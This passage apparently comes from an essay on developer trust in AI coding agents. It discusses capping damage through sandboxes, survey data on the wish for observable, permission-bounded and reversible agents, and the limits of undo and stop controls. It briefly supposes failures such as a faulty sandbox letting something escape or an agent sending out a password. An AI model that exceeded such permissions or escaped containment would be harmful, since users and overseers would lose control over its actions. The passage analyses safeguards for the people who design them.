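Users can also feel safer because an agent can do less harm, even if they see no more of its work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and argues for capping the damage. At the London event, Anthropic announced sandboxes that companies can run on their own infrastructure, which Nolan saw as a possible attempt to reassure executives.

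Sidecar offers limited evidence that restricting what an agent can do reassures users. Participants said they felt free to try out unfinished ideas because Sidecar can't change their work. Two said they normally have to tell an agent explicitly not to start work. A developer who trusts that a planning mode can't edit files has less reason to watch every line.

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, the most common request was for agents that do the work reliably (66% of the 175 responses). But in 59% of responses, developers asked for at least one of three other things: agents that are observable (35%), bounded by permissions and other safeguards (34%), or reversible, so that users can limit or undo mistakes (19%). One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily cause "a large, silent failure".

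The 59% includes people who asked only to see what the agent does, so it isn't evidence that a majority wanted control. The published counts imply that between 34% and 54% of responses asked for limits or a way to undo mistakes. At least 43 responses, about a quarter, asked for one of these without asking to see more. A longer list of actions wouldn't give those developers what they asked for.

Yocco suggests choosing between these remedies based on whether the user can reverse the action. If an important action is reversible, the agent can go ahead, tell the user and offer an undo button. If it isn't, as with deleting a server, the agent should show what it intends to do and wait for permission.

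Each control has gaps. An undo button can restore an edited file but can't recall a password the agent has sent to a server. A stop button helps only users who have noticed something wrong, so it still depends on a display. A faulty sandbox reassures people as much as a sound one until something escapes, so vendors need to test the limits they advertise.

Control also does less for the other worries. A stop button lets a user abandon a stalled run, and staying on an older version would help someone who distrusts an update, at least if the vendor made its changes in the program and not on its servers. But undoing an agent's work doesn't teach anyone how the project fits together. Some developers deal with that worry by working without an agent. 51% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they do this when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill.
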